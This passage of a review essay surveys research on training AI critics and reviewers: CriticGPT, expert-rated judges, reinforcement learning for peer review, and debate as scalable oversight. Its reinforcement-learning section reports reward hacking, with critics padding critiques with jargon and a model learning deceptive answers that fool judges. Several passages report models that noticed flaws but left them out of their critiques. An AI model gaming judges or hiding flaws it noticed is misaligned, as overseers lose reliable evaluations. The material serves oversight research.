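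Some of the extra flaws might have been false objections that people accepted from the model. To check, the team had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. People found the intended flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% with it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were nearly as sound as the rest. The largest increase was in criticisms people classed as minor, but they also found more major and critical flaws.

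The models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without being able to state the flaw. To measure this gap, the researchers had a model write two summaries, then chose the better one using either the model's own estimate of whether each had flaws or its written critiques, which people checked for validity and severity. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, and the gap was the same for larger and smaller models. But on addition problems, choosing by the written critiques worked better. When judging summaries, the models may have relied partly on clues that aren't valid criticisms, such as a writing style typical of careless authors.

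The problem persists in newer models. For *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, and the models often reached the right answer without mentioning them. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with this silent correction, and strengthening that pattern improved error detection. A model may therefore have registered a problem even when its critique raises no objections.

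### Planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic three times and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once.

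The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the damaged code. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI also used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, for ChatGPT. The planted bug made the rankings more reliable, because a contractor who knows the bug can easily check whether a critique mentions it.

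CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human contractors who reviewed the code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. For natural errors, which contractors had already found in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But the critics that caught the most bugs also invented the most. To control this, the team generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and picked the one with the highest value of

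reward model's score + (bonus × number of comments).

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one ranks higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. Critiques chosen with a larger bonus catch more bugs but raise more false alarms, and the researchers did not know which balance was best. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than either setting, catching about as many bugs as the model alone and including fewer invented ones.

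Training on planted bugs seems to have made the critiques more substantive. Critics trained without them did much worse, even on natural errors, though GPT-4 rather than people made that comparison. CriticGPT also helped outside programming. Contractors reviewed ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in 6% of cases. The difference may come partly from which answers CriticGPT flagged and partly from its influence on the contractors.

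OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some detection to avoid false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people stop using a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, a correct comment saves an hour, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 10 minutes on average, but one with a 30% chance loses 6. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from its AI code reviewer. The company keeps this reviewer separate from the checkers it uses to train its models, which can be oversensitive because no person has to read their comments.

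Critiques of code are easier for contractors to check than critiques of philosophical arguments, because running the program can often confirm a bug.

### Expert ratings

For contested arguments, an expert's opinion of a critique is the best available signal. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) uses the ratings in the LMCA dataset to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to judge critiques.

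Experts had mostly given ratings without explaining them, so the researchers had few examples of good reasoning to train on. Instead, they asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and recorded the probability it gave to each digit. If the model gives 20% to 2, 50% to 3 and 30% to 4, its rating is the weighted average, 3.1. This calculation gives the same rating every time, whereas a judge that reasons in writing may give a different rating on each run.

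Training only on the average of the model's predicted ratings would reward some bad predictions. If the expert's rating is 3, a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 6 has the right average, even though it predicts that the critique is either worthless or fairly good. The researchers instead trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. With a spread of one digit, for example, the target would be about 40% on 3, 24% each on 2 and 4, 5% each on 1 and 5, and almost nothing elsewhere. This penalises near misses only slightly, which makes sense because experts are uncertain too.

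The trained model beat the original on the test critiques in all five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the original rated 29% of the worthless model-written critiques 0.9 or higher, while the trained model rated none of them that high.

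The main training runs stopped too early. On one of the five divisions, the standard three passes through the training data reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve passes reduced it to 0.053. The longer run used only 262 critiques, so a small number of expert ratings can greatly reduce the error.

To test whether the judge had learned to mark down text that sounds as if a model wrote it, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the gains remained. This rules out reliance on memorised phrases, but it is weaker evidence that the judge follows the argument. Rewording also barely changed the original model's ratings, and that model had given worthless critiques very high marks. It may have responded to features that remain after rewording, such as a confident structure, and the trained model may still do so. Since most of the ratings came from one researcher, the trained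 model may also have learned some of that person's tastes.

The trained model only rates critiques. Nobody has yet reported using its ratings to train a critic to write critiques that score highly. The researchers call this a natural next step and expect the critic to exploit weaknesses in the rating model.

### Turning arguments into premises

Philosophy teachers often have students rewrite an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion before criticising it. Part of the camera memo would become:

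1. The town put cameras at twelve junctions in January 2024.
2. Crashes there fell from 40 in 2023 to 28 in 2024.
3. Without the cameras, there would have been 40 crashes in 2024 (unstated).
4. So the cameras prevented twelve crashes.

The memo never states premise 3. Once it is written out, a critic can ask what supports it and see that the figures for other junctions are missing.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tested whether reconstructing arguments helps models. They built a program in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites an argument and translates it into formal logic. Other software checks that the conclusion follows from the premises and removes any premise that the proof doesn't need. A model judge then checks that the result is accurate, complete and free of padding, and sends it back to be redone if not. The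 dataset has 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. On average, 41% of an argument's premises were unstated in the original.

The team trained small Qwen models on these reconstructions and then on seven tests, which included choosing an argument's missing premise, comparing the quality of arguments and answering questions about legal reasoning. The larger of the two main models did better on all seven than a copy trained only on the tests. It scored 62.9 on legal reasoning, compared with the copy's 54.7, but five of the seven gains were under three points. Models of this size that trained on free-form analyses of arguments scored lower than the copy on six of the seven tests.

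The results were less consistent for models that could already follow instructions. Without further training on the tests, one model improved on five of the tests and got worse on two, while another improved on six and got worse on one.

In these tests, a model chooses or classifies but never writes a critique. Including fallacious arguments in the training lowered the scores, probably because the tests contain few fallacies, so the researchers left those arguments out. But a critic has to deal with bad arguments, so the best training data for these tests may not be the best for a critic.

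### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several critiques of the same text, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A popular version called GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four critiques score 3, 5, 5 and 7, their adjusted scores are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The model becomes more likely to write critiques like the last one, whatever the reason for its high score.

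This leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Suppose a judge adds up to two points for confident technical language. A plain comment that the camera memo has no figures for other junctions might deserve and receive 7 points. The critic can raise that to 9 by adding jargon, without improving the criticism. Once real flaws become hard to find, adding jargon is the easier way to gain points. This risk is realistic for critiques because the model judge in Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature* reviews often gave credit for precise technical language without checking the claim.

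Testing a critic with a second model judge may not reveal that it has only learned to get high scores from the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small model trained to get high scores from one judge learned to write deceptive answers that also scored well with a much larger judge and on a popular benchmark. That experiment involved general requests rather than critiques, but it is a good reason to check whether people or an answer key confirmed each trained critic's improvement.

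**Rewarding a better revision.** One alternative is to have another model revise the text and reward the critic if the revision is better. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems in *Critique-RL*. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the critic became too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. When the team gave a larger reward for fixing a wrong answer than for preserving a right one, the critic became too aggressive and led the other model to change correct answers. The team solved this by first rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, then adding the reward for a correct revision. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others. The team measured these gains against an answer key, so the critic could not have produced them by persuading a judge, but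 most arguments have no such key.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained critics of creative writing and research reports using a model judge that reads the original text, the critique and the revision together. The judge checks whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. A small critic trained this way outperformed a much larger untrained one, as well as critics rewarded only for the critique or only for the revision. Larger untrained critics wrote critiques that looked better to a judge but led to hardly any more improvement on average. Models scored all the main results, including the quality of the final texts.

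This kind of reward could discourage some of the most substantive criticisms. A language model revising the camera memo can't obtain crash figures for other junctions, so the most important objection to the memo might get a lower reward than a suggestion to reorganise it.

**Matching human critiques.** *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that critique two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward only the choice, but a model can guess right half the time. When the models chose correctly, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were still flawed. In one example, a model praised the better answer's structure and called both answers factually correct, but the human critic had rejected the other answer for historical errors.

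Models trained with an added reward for raising the main points in a human critique chose the better answer more often. In a check on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified sound critiques 92% of the time when it matched them against the human critic's main points, but only 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct. This small check suggests that a judge without a human reference is a poor source of reward. However, matching gives no reward for a valid criticism that the human critic missed.

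**Rewarding better peer reviews.** The rewards used to train models to review research papers usually combine several scores. *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards agreement with human ratings of the paper, correct formatting and a model judge's approval. *REM-CTX* (2026) adds a reward for using information about the paper's figures and novelty. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a system called REMOR rewards criticism, relevance and actionable suggestions.

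Only some of these scores require the model to find a flaw, and the others can rise before those do. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), the reviewer learned to number its citations consistently within about 100 training steps. Its criticisms became more specific and its arguments better structured over the next 700 steps.

*ActReview* trained a small model on about 40,000 exchanges between conference reviewers and authors. An author's reply often shows how to fix a problem, so GPT-5.4 used the replies to turn reviewers' complaints into a diagnosis and a plan for revision. The model was then rewarded according to a checklist written for each case. Two annotators compared its output with GPT-5.1's on 200 cases without knowing which was which. Counting ties as half, they preferred its suggestions 56.3% of the time for usefulness in revision and 51.3% for technical accuracy. They preferred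 its diagnoses 49.6% of the time for technical accuracy. The training made the advice more practical but did not make the model noticeably better than GPT-5.1 at identifying what was wrong.

Reinforcement learning with the same checklist for every paper did no better overall than training without reinforcement learning, while using a separate checklist for each paper raised the scores considerably. But GPT-5.4 wrote the checklists, used them to give rewards, and graded this comparison. The test cases also leave out flaws that no revision could fix, which are often the most serious.

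### Evidence that training found more flaws

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of trained reviewers. Its system reads a paper one part at a time and logs claims to verify, open questions and findings. It can return to earlier entries as it reads, and it must cite the log for every strength or weakness in the final review. Training rewards valid steps, a complete review, agreement with human scores, and high ratings from a model judge for technical depth and grounding in the paper.

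The team tested it on 115 of the papers that Dycke and Gurevych had altered to break the reasoning, and checked whether each review mentioned the planted flaw. Dycke and Gurevych had looked only for an average change in the reviews. All four reviewers in the table use the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same training papers.

| Reviewer | Training | Planted flaws reported |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | Imitating example reviews | 2% |
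| DeepReview | Imitating example reviews | 5% |
| ReviewRL (rebuilt by the team) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 17% |
| ProReviewer | Imitation, then reinforcement learning, with the log | 27% |

After imitation training, these models wrote reviews that rarely caught flawed reasoning. Reinforcement learning probably helped, and the log probably did too, since ReviewRL and ProReviewer had the same rewards. Much larger models prompted with other reviewing methods found 15% to 21% of the flaws. ProReviewer still missed nearly three quarters of them. It recorded some of the missed flaws in its log but left them out of the review, much like the models that noticed flaws in summaries without stating them.

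Five experienced reviewers also compared the systems' reviews of 50 papers without knowing which system wrote each review. They judged ProReviewer's reviews more actionable, better grounded and technically deeper than those of every other system. None of these ratings directly measured whether the criticisms were correct.

Some of the measured benefit of reinforcement learning came from the model producing more complete, correctly formatted reviews. Only 29.2% of its reviews met that standard after imitation training alone, compared with 98.7% after reinforcement learning. The average quality score rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when failed reviews were included, but by only 0.15 among successful ones.

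### Debate as help for a weaker judge

A critic can also be useful if its objection helps a less capable judge check an answer, even if the objection convinces no one by itself. In debate, one model defends an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. Debate and model-written critiques are both proposed methods of scalable oversight.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model, the critic, independently decided whether the solution was right and gave its reasons. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge did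 its own checking.

| Critic | Judge | Task | Improvement (points) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In one problem, a program had to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected s only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so the branch sizes of a tree with three points can't add up to 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

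In a failed debate, the critic correctly observed that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge dismissed this substantive criticism without reading the code, claiming that the program had a special rule for that case when it did not.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings. Judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairings, so they can't be sure their explanation holds generally, and they have not tested debate on arguments without a known answer.

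Training a critic to convince a judge may be harder than training it to be right. In an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic earned its reward only by persuading a model judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or rarely changed its verdict. Recchia and colleagues raise the related worry that, in a debate, a model that relies on patterns it can't put into words may win more often by defending an answer that is easy to argue for than by defending the one it rates most likely to be correct.

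### Prompts, evidence and tools

Users who can't train a model can still change its instructions and tools. Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer's procedure and three others on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model without further training. Model judges gave the reviews written with ProReviewer's procedure an average quality score of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the next best procedure. The largest difference between the two was in how actionable the reviews were, followed by how well readers could verify the criticisms.

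Requiring a system to cite evidence doesn't ensure that the evidence is accurate. When two people audited 120 points from the trained version's reviews, the cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. The system sometimes read a number from the wrong row or column of a table, or added an explanation that wasn't in the paper. A reader who checked a criticism only against the log would have missed these errors.

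Tools can improve both detection and precision. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read a whole code repository and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. Changing only the instructions mostly improved either detection or precision and worsened the other. The model raised fewer false alarms when told to report only the most serious problems, and found more bugs when told to report everything.

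Telling GPT-5.1 to state what to revise, where and how did not help it in the *ActReview* comparison. Annotators preferred ActReview's suggestions for usefulness 59.7% of the time when GPT-5.1 had this instruction, slightly more than the 56.3% when it did not. Yang and colleagues' expert prompt likewise made criticisms more elaborate without adding much higher-order content.

The earlier results on proofs and grant proposals support dividing the text more strongly than adding personas. The dispute over GiveWell's red teaming provides no controlled evidence either way.
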